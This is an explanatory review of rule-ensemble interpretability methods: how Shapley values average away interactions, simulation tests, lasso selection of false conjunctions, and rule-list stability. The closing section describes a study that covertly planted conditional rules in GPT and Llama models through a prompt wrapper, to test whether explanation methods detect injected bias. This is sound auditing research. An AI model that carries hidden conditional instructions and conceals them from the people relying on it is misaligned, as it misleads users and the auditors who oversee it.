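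Shapley values are also assigned to individual inputs, so they don't show the conjunctions that made the rules worth reading. In exclusive-or, A gets +0.25 or −0.25 depending on B. These values average to zero whether A is true or false, so a curve of averages would be flat. The scatter around the curve indicates an interaction but doesn't identify B as the cause. Spadaccini and colleagues saw such scatter when they fitted their own rule ensemble to data from 10,000 participants in HELIUS, a health study in Amsterdam. People of the same age had quite different Shapley values for age. To find the sources of the scatter, they derived a second formula that assigns values to pairs of inputs. For cholesterol, one of the pairs was age and sex, and the effect of age differed most between men and women above age 52.

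The averaging can also hide reliance in individual cases. In the ensemble 3A − 4(A and B), again with fair and independent conditions, the prediction is −1 when both conditions hold. If A is revealed first, the expected prediction rises by 0.5, because A raises the output on average. If A is revealed after B, it falls by 0.5. The Shapley value of A is therefore zero, as it is in every other case where B holds, even though switching A changes the output by one unit in all of these cases, which make up half the population.

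## Simulations in which the true rules are known

Researchers cannot check a ranked list of rules against the true process behind real data, because that process is unknown. In a simulation, they choose a function, draw random inputs, compute the outcomes, add noise and fit the ensemble to the result. They can then compare the fitted rules with the function. Simulated data are usually cleaner than real data, so a failure in such a test is strong evidence against the method, but a success applies only to similar functions and inputs.

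### Friedman and Popescu's artificial data

Friedman and Popescu generated 5,000 cases with 100 independent inputs, each taking one of the ten values 0, 0.1, …, 0.9. The outcome depends on eight of the inputs:

F*(x) = 9 · exp(−3(1−x₁)²) · exp(−3(1−x₂)²) · exp(−3(1−x₃)²) − 0.8 · exp(−2(x₄−x₅)) + 2 sin²(πx₆) − 2.5(x₇−x₈)

The first term is a three-way interaction. It reaches 8.2 when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 0.9, and drops to 0.4 if any one of them falls to 0. The second is a two-way interaction, lowest when x₄ is small and x₅ is large. The third is a hump that peaks at x₆ = 0.5, and the last is a pair of straight lines with opposite slopes. The constants give the eight inputs roughly equal overall influence. The standard deviation of the noise is half that of the function.

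RuleFit extracted about 2,000 rules from 333 trees, and the lasso kept 351 terms. The table lists the six terms with the highest importance scores, scaled so that the top score is 100. For a rule, the last column gives the average difference in the true function F* between cases where the rule fires and cases where it does not. For a linear term, it gives the true slope.

| Term | Score | Coefficient | Support | True difference or slope |
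|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₆ between 0.25 and 0.75 | 100 | +0.57 | 0.49 | +1.29 |
| x₁ ≥ 0.35 and x₂ ≥ 0.45 and x₃ ≥ 0.45 | 99 | +0.79 | 0.15 | +2.93 |
| x₇ (linear) | 83 | −0.81 | | −2.50 |
| x₈ (linear) | 63 | +0.61 | | +2.50 |
| x₆ between 0.35 and 0.85 | 61 | +0.34 | 0.51 | +1.05 |
| x₄ < 0.35 and x₅ ≥ 0.45 | 58 | −0.38 | 0.25 | −1.83 |

The first rule's unscaled score is 0.57 × √(0.49 × 0.51) = 0.285, and the second's is 0.79 × √(0.15 × 0.85) = 0.282, which is 99% of the first. (The printed cut-offs of the last rule would give a support of 0.20, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

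The list describes very well which inputs matter and in which direction. It contains all eight relevant inputs and none of the 92 irrelevant ones, every sign is right, and the three-way and two-way combinations each appear as a single rule. However, the coefficients are between a fifth and a half of the true differences and slopes, because the lasso shrinks them and the other 345 terms account for part of the effects. Someone who read the six lines as a formula would therefore underestimate every effect. The partial dependence plots for x₇ and x₈ resemble the true lines fairly well, so the whole model has roughly the right slopes for these inputs, even though their linear terms have only a third and a quarter of the true slopes.

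The variable scores separate relevant from irrelevant inputs just as clearly, with no irrelevant input scoring more than 5% of what the relevant ones do. The regional scores also fit the function, since x₁, x₂ and x₃ dominate among the highest tenth of predictions, where their product is large, and x₄ to x₈ matter most among the lowest tenth.

Friedman and Popescu assessed the contribution of interactions using the average distance between the fitted function and the true one, as a fraction of the distance for a constant prediction. This error was 0.18 for the full model, 0.43 for a model whose rules each use one input, and 0.58 for linear terms only, so allowing interactions removed 58% of the error that remained without them. Measured against noisy outcomes in 50,000 new cases, the three errors were 0.49, 0.61 and 0.69, and allowing interactions removed only 20%. With real data, error can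 be measured only against noisy outcomes, which can make a model's interactions look much less important than they are.

Several features of the design made the task easy. The inputs are independent, so no irrelevant input could stand in for a relevant one. Each input has only ten values, which leaves the trees nine places to split. The parts of the function also suit the ensemble, because each is either a straight line or takes high or low values in a region that a few cut-offs can enclose. If the outcome had depended on whether x₁ + x₂ exceeds some value, the ensemble would have needed many rules to approximate the diagonal boundary in steps, and no single rule would have resembled the true condition. Friedman and Popescu acknowledge that functions in practice seldom have such sharp distinctions.

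### Telling interactions from chance

Friedman and Popescu checked for interactions with the H statistic, the share of variables' joint effect that their separate effects cannot reproduce. They compared it with its values in artificial data without interactions.

The artificial outcomes come from an additive model F_A, built from trees with two leaves:

ỹᵢ = F_A(xᵢ) + (y_p(i) − F_A(x_p(i)))

Here p is a random reordering of the cases, so each case keeps its additive prediction but receives the residual of some other case. (With two classes there are no such residuals to shuffle, so one draws each label at random, with probability (1 + F_A)/2 for the class coded 1, clipped between 0 and 1.) Friedman and Popescu fitted a full ensemble to each of ten such data sets, using the same settings as for the original data. They subtracted the mean of the ten H values from the original H and compared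 the difference with the standard deviation of the ten.

The results match the function. Inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ interact strongly with others, x₄ and x₅ interact somewhat less, and x₆ to x₁₀ show no sign of interacting. The pairwise results show x₁ interacting only with x₂ and x₃, and x₄ and x₅ interacting only with each other. The three-way statistic for x₁ and x₂ stands out only when x₃ is the third input.

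Ten artificial data sets are enough for effects this strong but few for weak ones. Even an H larger than all ten chance values would have a rank-based p-value of 1/11, or about 9%. The comparison for three-way interactions is also less strict than it looks, because the artificial data contain no interactions and so cannot be used to estimate how large the three-way statistic would become by chance in data with real two-way interactions.

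### Counting the planted rules

Friedman and Popescu's function contains no rules, so we can only judge whether RuleFit recovered it by how closely the fitted rules resemble it. In *BRP-GABLE*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) used a function made of eight rules. Six have a single condition, such as x₄ > 0, and the other two each combine two of those conditions. They repeated each simulation 100 times, with 20 independent inputs and 500 training cases. RuleFit kept more terms than their own method, and a smaller share of its terms had a single condition.

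They trace this to the conditions that tree rules inherit from earlier splits, which may force the ensemble to combine several longer rules to represent a simple effect of x₆. BRP-GABLE can add a one-condition rule at any stage. Part of the gap may come from the settings, since in the main comparison RuleFit could use three conditions per rule and BRP-GABLE only two, the most that any rule in the true function needed.

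Li and colleagues counted terms and conditions but did not check whether the eight true rules were among those returned. A short list can also indicate a poor fit. When they replaced the true rules with a smooth function of four inputs, RuleFit kept fewer terms than BRP-GABLE and predicted clearly worse.

In *Causal Rule Ensemble*, Lee, Bargagli-Stoffi and Dominici (2020) counted how many of the planted rules their method recovered. The method looks for groups of people who respond differently to a treatment. It estimates the effect on each person, then extracts and thins rules for those estimates much as RuleFit does. All ten inputs were yes-or-no, so the method had no cut-offs to estimate and a returned rule either matched a planted one or did not. With two or four planted rules and 1,000 or 2,000 people, the method returned four to seven rules, whereas a single causal tree returned 10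 to 84. It also found more of the planted rules than the tree did, especially when there were four. However, when only two rules were planted, at least half of the rules it returned were not planted ones.

Recovery of the true rules depends heavily on effect strength. *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026) scores the returned rules by F1, which is 1 when they exactly match the planted rules and falls with every missed or spurious rule. With 5,000 cases, F1 stayed below 0.05 at an effect strength of 0.01, exceeded 0.90 from 0.40 upwards and approached 1 from 0.60. With 10,000 cases, it passed 0.90 at 0.30 or 0.35, depending on how the method chose its splits. F1 for the inputs was at least as high as F1 for the rules. At the weakest effect, the method still selected some inputs but recovered hardly any rules. On this evidence, the inputs named in a rule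 list are more reliable than the exact conditions.

### A noisier test

Spadaccini and colleagues made the task harder. They used a standard benchmark function with five relevant inputs:

y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. In the usual version, noise makes up less than 5% of the variation in y. They raised this share to about 80%, which is closer to the level in health data. They tried six sample sizes from 100 to 5,000 cases, with 10 or 30 inputs in total, and fitted each method to five data sets per setting.

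RuleFit dropped the linear terms altogether and used rules to represent the straight-line effects of x₄ and x₅, which should have been the easiest part to recover. HorseRule, the Bayesian relative of RuleFit, did little better. Nalenz and Villani, who developed HorseRule, had found a milder version of the problem in cleaner data with 1,000 cases, where the outcome was a weighted sum of five inputs with slopes of 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1. The errors in RuleFit's five slopes added up to 1.05, compared with 0.28 for HorseRule and 0.14 for ordinary regression. A list without linear terms is therefore weak evidence that an effect is not linear.

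Spadaccini and colleagues blame how HorseRule shrinks its coefficients. One setting controls the overall shrinkage of both rules and linear terms, so thousands of useless rules increase the shrinkage of the linear terms too. Their own method, RuleSHAP, gives the two groups separate settings. It also fits a linear model first and grows its trees on the residuals, so that the rules describe only what the linear model cannot.

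They then compared each method's Shapley values with the true effect of each input. In small samples, RuleSHAP was best at recovering the linear effects and keeping the values for irrelevant inputs near zero, but it missed the curved effect of x₃ entirely. HorseRule and random forests recovered more of that curve but also produced effects for inputs that have none. In larger samples, RuleSHAP matched or beat the others on every input, including x₃. The benchmark gives an advantage to methods that favour linear effects, since four of its five relevant inputs have effects that are at least partly linear.

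In a second experiment, Spadaccini and colleagues compared the uncertainty intervals of RuleSHAP, HorseRule and BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which predicts with a sum of many small trees. All three draw thousands of plausible versions of the fitted model. Computing an input's Shapley value for a given case in every version gives a 95% interval, and the effect counts as significant if the interval excludes zero. The team generated 100 data sets at each of three sizes (500, 1,000 and 3,000 cases), with five relevant and five irrelevant inputs. RuleSHAP found the fewest significant effects for irrelevant inputs and the most for relevant ones. HorseRule was second best at separating the two groups, and BART was worst. A RuleSHAP fit took about six hours for 1,000 cases and almost five days for 5,000, though with far more draws than most users would need.

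### Why the intervals come out too narrow

BART and HorseRule flag too many irrelevant inputs as important because their intervals understate the uncertainty. In a rule ensemble, much of this problem comes from using the same data to find the rules and to weight them.

Suppose the outcome is pure noise and a tree picks the best of 20 unrelated conditions. Each has a 5% chance of looking significant, but the best has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰). A regression on the winning condition still applies the ordinary 5% test, as if it were the only condition examined. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of statistical methods for this problem, calls the practice double dipping. In a random forest, each tree sees about 63% of the cases, so every rule was fitted to nearly two thirds of the data that later determine its coefficient.

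The direct remedy is to find the rules in one part of the data and weight them in another. Nalenz and Villani, who warn that HorseRule's double use of data can distort its uncertainty estimates, measured how a half-and-half split affects accuracy. The typical prediction error rose by 54% on a data set of 308 diamonds and by 25% on the 506 Boston neighbourhoods, but by only 1% on 4,177 abalone. Lee and colleagues routinely split their data and got the best estimates when they used a quarter of the cases to find rules and the rest to estimate effects. With 1,000 cases or more, this was slightly more accurate than a method that used all the data at once and returned no rules, but with 500 cases it was clearly less accurate. *Inference with Randomized Regression Trees* (2024) describes a compromise for single trees, in which adding random noise to the selection step lets one use all the data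 for inference and gives much shorter intervals than splitting.

RuleSHAP also adds noise, but to the outcomes. It fits a random forest and predicts each case using only the trees that did not train on it. It then draws new outcomes at random around those predictions for each tree in a second forest, and takes its rules from that forest. A chance pattern in the original outcomes is less likely to survive the redrawing. In one example with 1,000 cases, rules from an ordinary forest gave an irrelevant input significant effects at some of its values, and rules from the modified forest did not. However, the redrawn outcomes still centre on predictions learned from the same data, so the method reduces the double use of the data but does not eliminate it. Spadaccini and colleagues leave to later work a thorough study of whether the intervals contain the true effect as often as they should.

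Even with better intervals for the coefficients, we could not test RuleFit's importance scores against zero. Suppose a useless rule has 50% support and the plausible values of its coefficient are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The 95% interval for the coefficient runs from −0.196 to 0.196, which includes zero. The rule's score is half the absolute value of the coefficient, so its interval runs from 0.0016 to 0.112. This interval excludes zero, as it would for any rule, because a coefficient drawn from a continuous distribution is practically never exactly zero. Rounding can make the lower limit look like zero. In Nalenz and Villani's HorseRule model of Boston house values, the lower limit of the score is 0.00 for eight of the ten highest-ranked terms, on a scale where the top term scores 1. Those limits suggest that the data provide little evidence that most of the top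 ten terms are important, but they are not tests.

In a side experiment, Spadaccini and colleagues showed that other common shortcuts can fail badly. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 cases each from the same benchmark function, this time with five relevant and 25 irrelevant inputs, all independent. One shortcut uses published intervals for input importance in a random forest. At a nominal error rate of 5%, this method classified 2,438 of 2,500 irrelevant inputs as important, a false positive rate of 97.5%.

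The other shortcut, used in several medical studies, has two steps. The researcher fits boosted trees and keeps the eight inputs with the largest Shapley values, then tests those eight in a linear regression on the same data. Over the 100 data sets, 309 irrelevant inputs reached the second step, and 68 of them (22%) tested as significant. Those 68 are under 3% of all 2,500 irrelevant inputs, so the procedure rarely flags any particular irrelevant input. But readers of a ranked list see only the inputs that survived the first step, and among the irrelevant ones that did, the error rate is more than four times the nominal rate.

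Irrelevant inputs can also be added to real data. Before fitting RuleSHAP to the Amsterdam health data, Spadaccini and colleagues added four columns of random numbers. With 10,000 participants, none of the four had a significant effect on blood pressure or cholesterol. This tests whether the method detects effects where there are none, while preserving the correlations among the real inputs. Because the random columns are unrelated to everything else, the test cannot show whether the model has assigned importance to an input that is only correlated with the one that matters.

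## What happens to the list when the model is fitted again

With real data, the true rules are unknown, but we can fit the model again and check whether it produces the same list. Bénard and colleagues did this with records from a semiconductor factory, where 590 measurements help to predict which of 1,567 items fail a test. They ran RuleFit twice on the same data, so only the random parts of the procedure differed. The first run kept 14 rules and the second kept 30. The two lists share no rules, even when rules are compared only by the combination of measurements they use.

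The lists agree more on single measurements than on combinations of them. Of the 24 measurements in the first list, 16 also appear in the second. Measurement 60 appears in half of the first list's rules and in nearly a third of the second's. Each list would support a conclusion drawn from the other that measurement 60 matters, but not a decision based on a particular combination.

### Near-duplicate rules

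If each boosted tree contributes only 1% of its prediction, 99% of the pattern it fitted remains in the residuals, and the next tree fits it again. The next tree also uses a different random part of the data, so it may split at 6.64 rooms instead of 6.62. Hundreds of trees therefore produce hundreds of slightly different versions of a few conditions. Liu and Mazumder computed the correlations between the rules from 500 trees of depth two and found many close to 1.

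The lasso then has to choose among these versions. Suppose that two rules fire on exactly the same training cases and should together add 2 to the prediction. One rule can have a coefficient of 2, or both can have a coefficient of 1. The predictions are the same, so only the penalty can settle the matter:

| Penalty (with λ = 1) | One rule with coefficient 2 | Two rules with coefficient 1 |
|---|---|---|
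| Lasso: absolute value | 2 | 2 |
| Ridge: square | 4 | 2 |
| FIRE: minimax concave | 1 | 1.5 |

When two rules match on every training case, the lasso penalty is the same whichever one gets the weight, so the choice depends on details of the software. If the rules differ on a few cases, the choice depends on the noise in those cases. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2020) calls this the main reason RuleFit is unstable.

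The other two penalties do favour a particular way of dividing the effect between the two rules. Ridge regression divides it equally, which is stable but never shortens the list. The penalty in FIRE grows more slowly as a coefficient gets larger and eventually stops growing (in the table it is |a| − a²/4 up to a coefficient of 2 and constant beyond that), so it favours keeping only one of the rules. Liu and Mazumder report that FIRE has up to 46% less test error than RuleFit when both methods extract small sets of rules. But chance still largely determines which of two near-duplicates is kept.

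### False rules that survive unlimited data

A larger sample solves these problems only under certain conditions, which Zhao and Yu (2006) worked out in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*. To check their irrepresentable condition, one takes each candidate that is not in the true model, predicts it from the true predictors by linear regression, multiplies each coefficient by the sign (+1 or −1) of that predictor's true effect, and adds up the results. If every sum lies between −1 and 1, the lasso can find exactly the right set as the data grow. If any sum lies outside that range, no choice of penalty will reliably do so.

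Rules built from trees easily break this condition. Suppose the outcome is A + B plus noise, where A and B are independent conditions that each hold for 60% of cases. The trees also offer the rule "A and B", which is not part of the true model. The best linear prediction of that rule from A and B has a coefficient of 0.6 on each, because when A holds, the rule applies in the 60% of cases where B also holds. Both true effects are positive, so the coefficients add up to 1.2, which exceeds 1, and the lasso selects the false rule however large the sample is.

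The lasso adds the false rule "A and B" because it shrinks the coefficients of A and B. Suppose the loss is half the mean squared error and the model contains only A and B. The penalty pulls both coefficients below 1 by the same amount δ, which leaves δA + δB unexplained. The lasso stops shrinking A's coefficient when the covariance of A with this remainder equals λ, so 0.24δ = λ. The covariance of "A and B" with the same remainder is 0.288δ, or 1.2λ, so adding the false rule reduces the error faster than it increases the penalty.

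If the candidates are just these three rules, one can solve for the coefficients exactly:

| λ | Coefficient of A and of B | Coefficient of "A and B" | Rule score of A and of B | Rule score of "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.18 |

Zhao and Yu's condition concerns which rules enter the list, not how high they rank. With a weak penalty, the false rule ranks far below the true ones, so a reader who looks only at the top of the list is not misled. Above λ ≈ 0.10 the false rule ranks first, and from 0.16 it is the only rule left. A penalty that strong reduces accuracy considerably here, and nobody with plenty of data would choose it to minimise prediction error. An analyst who wants a very short list might well use one, and would then report a conjunction although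 the true model is a sum.

Rarer conditions don't help much. If A and B each hold for 40% of cases, the sum for "A and B" is 0.8 and the lasso can leave that rule out. But the sum for "neither A nor B" is then −1.2, which fails the test, and any tree that splits on A and then on B in both branches also produces that rule. Rescaling the rules to equal variance makes the test harder to pass, and "A and B" then fails it whenever each condition holds for more than a third of cases, instead of more than half.

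Near-duplicates usually pass, but by a small margin. If the true rule is "x > 0.50", with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum for "x > 0.49" is 0.98. That leaves a margin of 0.02λ, which noise easily exceeds. With 500 cases, a noise standard deviation of 1 and λ = 0.05, the duplicate enters the model alongside the true rule about 40% of the time. Reducing that to 1% at the same λ would take about 50,000 cases.

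### Interactions that come from correlated inputs

Near-duplicates can also involve different inputs, and then the list may show an interaction that does not exist. Suppose the outcome is one unit higher when x₁ lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and x₂ equals x₁ in 96% of cases and is an unrelated random value in the rest. Once a tree has split at x₁ > 0.25, splitting that branch at x₁ < 0.75 reduces the variance by 0.222, and splitting it at x₂ < 0.75 reduces it by 0.206, only 7% less. In a small or noisy sample, the split on x₂ sometimes gives the larger reduction, and the tree then produces the rule "x₁ > 0.25 and x₂ < 0.75". This rule predicts nearly as well as the true one but suggests that x₁ and x₂ interact.

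Friedman and Popescu address this choice by giving a bonus to splits on an input that the path already uses. A bonus of 20% would raise the first figure to 0.267, making the choice less likely to change by chance. However, the bonus favours whichever input the tree split on first. If that happens to be x₂, the tree is more likely to use x₂ for the upper limit as well, and the rule then shows no interaction but contains the wrong input.

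The H statistic cannot correct this, because the fitted ensemble contains the interaction. Fitting the model again is more informative. If one run gives "x₁ > 0.25 and x₂ < 0.75" and the next gives "x₂ > 0.25 and x₁ < 0.75", the model can probably use either input in place of the other.

### Measuring stability

Researchers usually compare two lists with the Dice-Sørensen index:

stability = 2 × (number of rules in both lists) / (length of the first list + length of the second)

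If one run returns six rules, another returns four, and three rules appear in both, the stability is 2 × 3 / (6 + 4) = 0.6. Stability is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no rules in common.

Two rules count as the same only if they match exactly, so "more than 6.62 rooms" and "more than 6.64 rooms" are different rules. Trees split between observed values, so two separate samples of a continuous input practically never give the same split. Bénard and colleagues point out that any ordinary tree-based method would therefore score zero. To compare methods, they first group the values of each continuous input into ten bins with equal numbers of observations, which turns many near-duplicates into one rule.

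Analysts also rarely have a second sample. Instead, they divide the data into ten parts, fit the model ten times with a different part left out each time, and average the index over all pairs of fits. Any two fits share eight ninths of their training cases, so the average overestimates how stable a list would be in a new group of patients or a new batch of products.

The index ignores coefficients and order. Two lists with the same rules in reverse order have a stability of 1, although someone reading from the top would see different rules first. A rule's coefficient can even change sign without affecting the index. *SR4-Fit* describes a rule for American congressional districts, roughly "Democratic vote at most 48.7% and Republican vote above 45.5% in earlier elections", which usually predicts a Republican win. In several of the 30 trials its coefficient was negative, so it counted towards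 a Democratic win. *SR4-Fit* attributes this to age and education levels in those districts, but overlapping rules that offset each other could produce the same reversal.

A model that does little can also easily be highly stable. Bénard and colleagues give the example of a model that always predicts the average, which barely changes when refitted but conveys nothing about the inputs. In *SR4-Fit*'s tests on car fuel consumption, the single decision tree had a perfect stability of 1, with one rule. Readers therefore need the model's accuracy and the length of its list to interpret a stability score.

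### Selecting rules by frequency

SIRUS uses repetition to choose rules, keeping those that appear most often across a random forest. A condition that appears independently in hundreds of trees is unlikely to depend on a few cases. SIRUS allows splits only at fixed quantiles, so near-duplicates merge and are counted together. It then drops any rule that is a linear combination of more frequent ones. For regression, it weights the remaining rules by ridge regression with no negative weights instead of averaging them.

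SIRUS also keeps growing trees until two runs on the same data would share 95% of their rules on average. On nine of the classification data sets, this took between about 4,200 and 20,700 trees, roughly ten times as many as a forest needs for accurate predictions. On the semiconductor data, two runs of SIRUS returned the same six rules, with about the same accuracy as RuleFit. In the first rule, 4% of items fail when measurement 60 is below 5.51, and 17% fail otherwise.

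Bénard and colleagues compared SIRUS with RuleFit and node harvest on 19 public classification data sets and, in the later paper, on eight regression data sets. RuleFit used rules only, without linear terms. Averaging the published figures over the data sets gives:

| | RuleFit | Node harvest | SIRUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: stability | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Classification: number of rules | 23 | 30 | 16 |
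| Classification: error (1 − AUC) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Regression: stability | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Regression: number of rules | 33 | 38 | 8 |
| Regression: share of variance unexplained | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

(The classification error is the chance that the model ranks a random negative case above a random positive one. Random forests had average errors of 0.09 and 0.35.)

SIRUS was more stable than RuleFit on all 27 data sets, usually by a wide margin. All three methods used binned data in these stability tests, so binning alone does not explain the difference. SIRUS was less accurate on average, but the gap varied widely between data sets. On the diabetes data, SIRUS left 56% of the variance unexplained with 12 rules, and RuleFit left 55% with 25. On the Boston house values, SIRUS left 30% unexplained with six rules and a stability of 0.82, whereas RuleFit left 16% with 54 rules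 and a stability of 0.19. With about 50 rules, SIRUS left 20% unexplained on the same data. Much of the loss in accuracy there therefore came from the short list rather than from how SIRUS selects rules.

SIRUS's stability has a second drawback for anyone looking for learned constraints. With 100 inputs and ten cut-offs each, there are about a thousand possible rules with one condition, a million with two and ten billion with three. Any particular three-condition rule is therefore rare across the trees, and SIRUS discards it. When Bénard and colleagues allowed three conditions, such rules appeared on only four of the 19 data sets. SIRUS also misses rare conditions because of its bins. A single cut-off on a continuous input cannot separate off less than about a tenth of the cases, so SIRUS cannot detect a threshold that only 1% exceed. If a model depends on such a threshold, or on three conditions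 at once, its SIRUS list could be very stable and still omit that dependence.

SIRUS also orders its list differently from RuleFit, ranking rules by how often they occur in the trees. In a model of ozone levels in Los Angeles, the top rule is "temperature below 65°F", which occurs in 29% of the trees. Whether it holds changes the prediction by 1.4 units (its weight, 0.12, times the difference between its two outcomes, 12). The third rule, "at least 65°F and visibility below 150 miles", occurs in only 6% of the trees but changes the prediction by 4.0 units, almost three times as much.

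Bénard and colleagues prove that SIRUS becomes perfectly stable as the sample grows, provided that each tree is fitted to a shrinking share of the cases and that no rule's long-run frequency falls exactly on the selection threshold. The list is then the one the forest procedure would produce with unlimited data, and it depends only on the distribution of the data. The proof does not show that this list matches the rules that generated the outcome.

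### A relaxed version of the lasso

*SR4-Fit* stays closer to RuleFit and changes the penalty. It gives every term two coefficients, β for making predictions and w for selecting which terms stay in the model. The lasso penalty applies to w, and a second penalty, (κ/2)(β − w)², keeps β and w close together. The fitting procedure alternates between adjusting β to fit the data with w fixed and updating w with β fixed. The second step sets each w to the value of β moved towards zero by λ/κ, or to exactly zero if the absolute value of β is smaller than λ/κ. For small coefficients, the two penalties together act like a squared penalty, so near-duplicate terms can share an effect, whereas the ordinary lasso would pick one arbitrarily.

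*SR4-Fit* reports 30 trials on each of 14 public data sets. On the six classification sets, its new penalty did not improve stability over RuleFit's. The two methods' stability scores are identical to four decimal places, ranging from 0.18 for data on *E. coli* proteins to 0.52 for vehicle outlines. The number and average length of the rules are also identical, which suggests that both methods kept the same rules and differed only in their coefficients.

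The regression results are mixed:

| Data set | RuleFit stability | SR4-Fit stability |
|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.500 | 0.501 |
| Bone density | 0.273 | 0.371 |
| Diabetes | 0.556 | 0.585 |
| Boston housing | 0.619 | 0.588 |
| Computer hardware | 0.414 | 0.615 |
| Fuel consumption | 0.500 | 0.374 |
| Ozone | 0.429 | 0.465 |
| Prostate | 0.503 | 0.557 |

SR4-Fit is ahead on six of the eight sets, though by only 0.001 on the abalone data, and behind on housing and fuel consumption.

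On seven of the eight data sets, RuleFit's stability figures here are higher than those Bénard and colleagues found, for example 0.62 instead of 0.19 for Boston housing. The exception is bone density, at 0.27 instead of 0.59. The figures are probably higher because they include linear terms. The diabetes data have ten inputs, and RuleFit's model had 18 terms in every trial. If all ten linear terms came back each time and none of the eight rules ever did, the index would be 10/18 = 0.556, the reported value. The average term length fits too. Ten terms with one input and eight rules with three conditions average 34/18 = 1.89, and *SR4-Fit* reports 1.88. The same calculation gives the reported stability for the housing data (13 inputs, 21 terms) and the abalone data (8 inputs, 16 terms).

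A stability of 0.56 or 0.62 can therefore occur even when every rule has been replaced. A linear term is identified only by its input, with no cut-off to match, so it always returns if the model keeps all the inputs. Computing the index for the rules alone would show whether the conjunctions are stable.

### What a short list leaves out

Short lists are easier to keep stable, and they often predict well. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko extracted ten rules for predicting household income from the General Social Survey data, and these explained five percentage points less of the variance than the full ensemble. That loss is small for someone who needs a compact predictor.

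The missing five points of explained variance can still include an important condition. A condition that holds for 1% of people and moves their predicted income by two standard deviations accounts for about 4% of the variance. Dropping it from the list could reduce explained variance by less than the five points these ten rules lose. Because explained variance averages over everyone, it can understate the importance of rare conditions, as RuleFit's score does.

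Liu and colleagues also prove error bounds for their method, which guarantee that the short list predicts nearly as well as the best possible combination of rules from the same ensemble under the same limit on complexity. The bounds do not guarantee that the list contains the same rules as that combination, or as the process behind the data. With so many near-duplicates available, a quite different list could predict equally well.

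### Equally accurate models that rely on different inputs

When two lists differ but predict equally well, we can't tell from the data which is right. In *All Models Are Wrong, but Many Are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) measure how much reliance on an input can vary among models that predict about equally well. They define a model's reliance on an input as its expected loss when that input is replaced with the value from a random other case, divided by its ordinary expected loss. A ratio of 1 means that the replacement doesn't change the expected loss. They call the range from the lowest to the highest reliance, among all models of a given type whose loss is within a chosen distance of the best, model class reliance.

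The range can be very wide. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ have standard normal distributions with a correlation of 0.95, and the outcome is X₁ + X₂ plus noise with a variance of 1. Three models predict it well:

| Model | Expected squared error | Reliance on X₁ | Reliance on X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ + X₂ | 1.00 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.95 X₁ | 1.10 | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| 1.95 X₂ | 1.10 | 1.0 | 7.9 |

Among models with up to 10% more error than the best, X₁ can be anything from unused to the dominant influence. A low maximum reliance would mean that no good model of this type uses the input much, and a high minimum would mean that every good model depends on it. When neither holds, an importance score from one fitted model reflects the fitting procedure as much as the data.

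Repeated fitting may not reveal this range. A procedure that always broke ties between X₁ and X₂ by choosing the input listed first would return the same list each time, with a stability of 1, and X₂ would never appear in it. SIRUS does not break ties so crudely, but it also converges on one list where many would predict equally well. Instability is therefore good evidence that the data do not determine which rules are chosen, but stability is much weaker evidence that they do.

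The meaning of a changed list depends on what the reader wants to know. Each of the two RuleFit lists for the semiconductor factory correctly gives the terms of its own fitted formula, but they cannot both be complete accounts of the factory, and an engineer has no reason to prefer one. When an ensemble imitates another model, that model stays the same from one fit to the next, so any change in the list comes from the imitation. The analyst can reduce the noise by generating many more outputs from the original model, but the conjunction "A and B" would appear even with unlimited data. More outputs of the usual kind would not separate marital status from household role in the census example either. A surrogate could use the wrong one in all of a hundred fits, and an analyst would find the error only by changing one of the two while holding the other fixed.

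## Rules planted in language models

When the ensemble imitates a language model, researchers can also test its ranked list against a known answer by planting a rule in the model. They make the model change its output under a condition they choose, fit the ensemble to the outputs, and check whether that condition ranks first.

In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Bias in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) planted rules in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o and in two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. In the simplest case, a model wrote at least three long paragraphs about the most common topics and one short sentence about all others. The ensemble's rules had to show that answer length depended on how common the topic was.

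### Turning topics and answers into numbers

A rule ensemble needs a table of numbers, but a language model takes in and returns text. Sovrano asked each model to list topics related to three of the United Nations' development goals (climate action, health and gender equality), then removed near-duplicates. This left between 4,180 topics (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 10,544 (Llama 3.1) per model. Each model then scored its own topics from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, according to how texts on the web usually present them. Four properties describe whether the content is conceptually dense, technically complicated, unambiguous or interdisciplinary. Three describe the tone (positive, negative or neutral). The other four are how common the topic is, how controversial it is, and how much its treatment varies between regions and over time.

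These 11 scores are the ensemble's inputs. Its seven outputs describe the text the model writes when asked to explain the topic. Ordinary software measures four of them: length in characters, sentiment, subjectivity and the Gunning fog index, a readability score that rises with longer sentences and words. For the other three, the model rates its own text from 1 to 5 for oversimplification, information overload and slanted framing.

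A small program around the model, called the wrapper, plants the rule. It looks up the topic's scores and, if they meet a condition, adds an instruction to the prompt without revealing the condition to the model. "Air Pollution" has a commonality score of 5, so the wrapper adds an instruction to write three long paragraphs. For "Age and Gender Parity Measures", which has a score of 2, the instruction is to write one short sentence.

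Sovrano used three sets of instructions, each more complicated than the last:

| Set | Condition | Instruction | Outputs that should respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-condition | Common ≤ 4 | Write one short sentence | Length and two ratings |
| Conjunctive | Common ≤ 2 and positive ≥ 3 | Write several paragraphs | Length, subjectivity and three ratings |
| | Positive ≥ 4 | Be subjective, sceptical and negative | |
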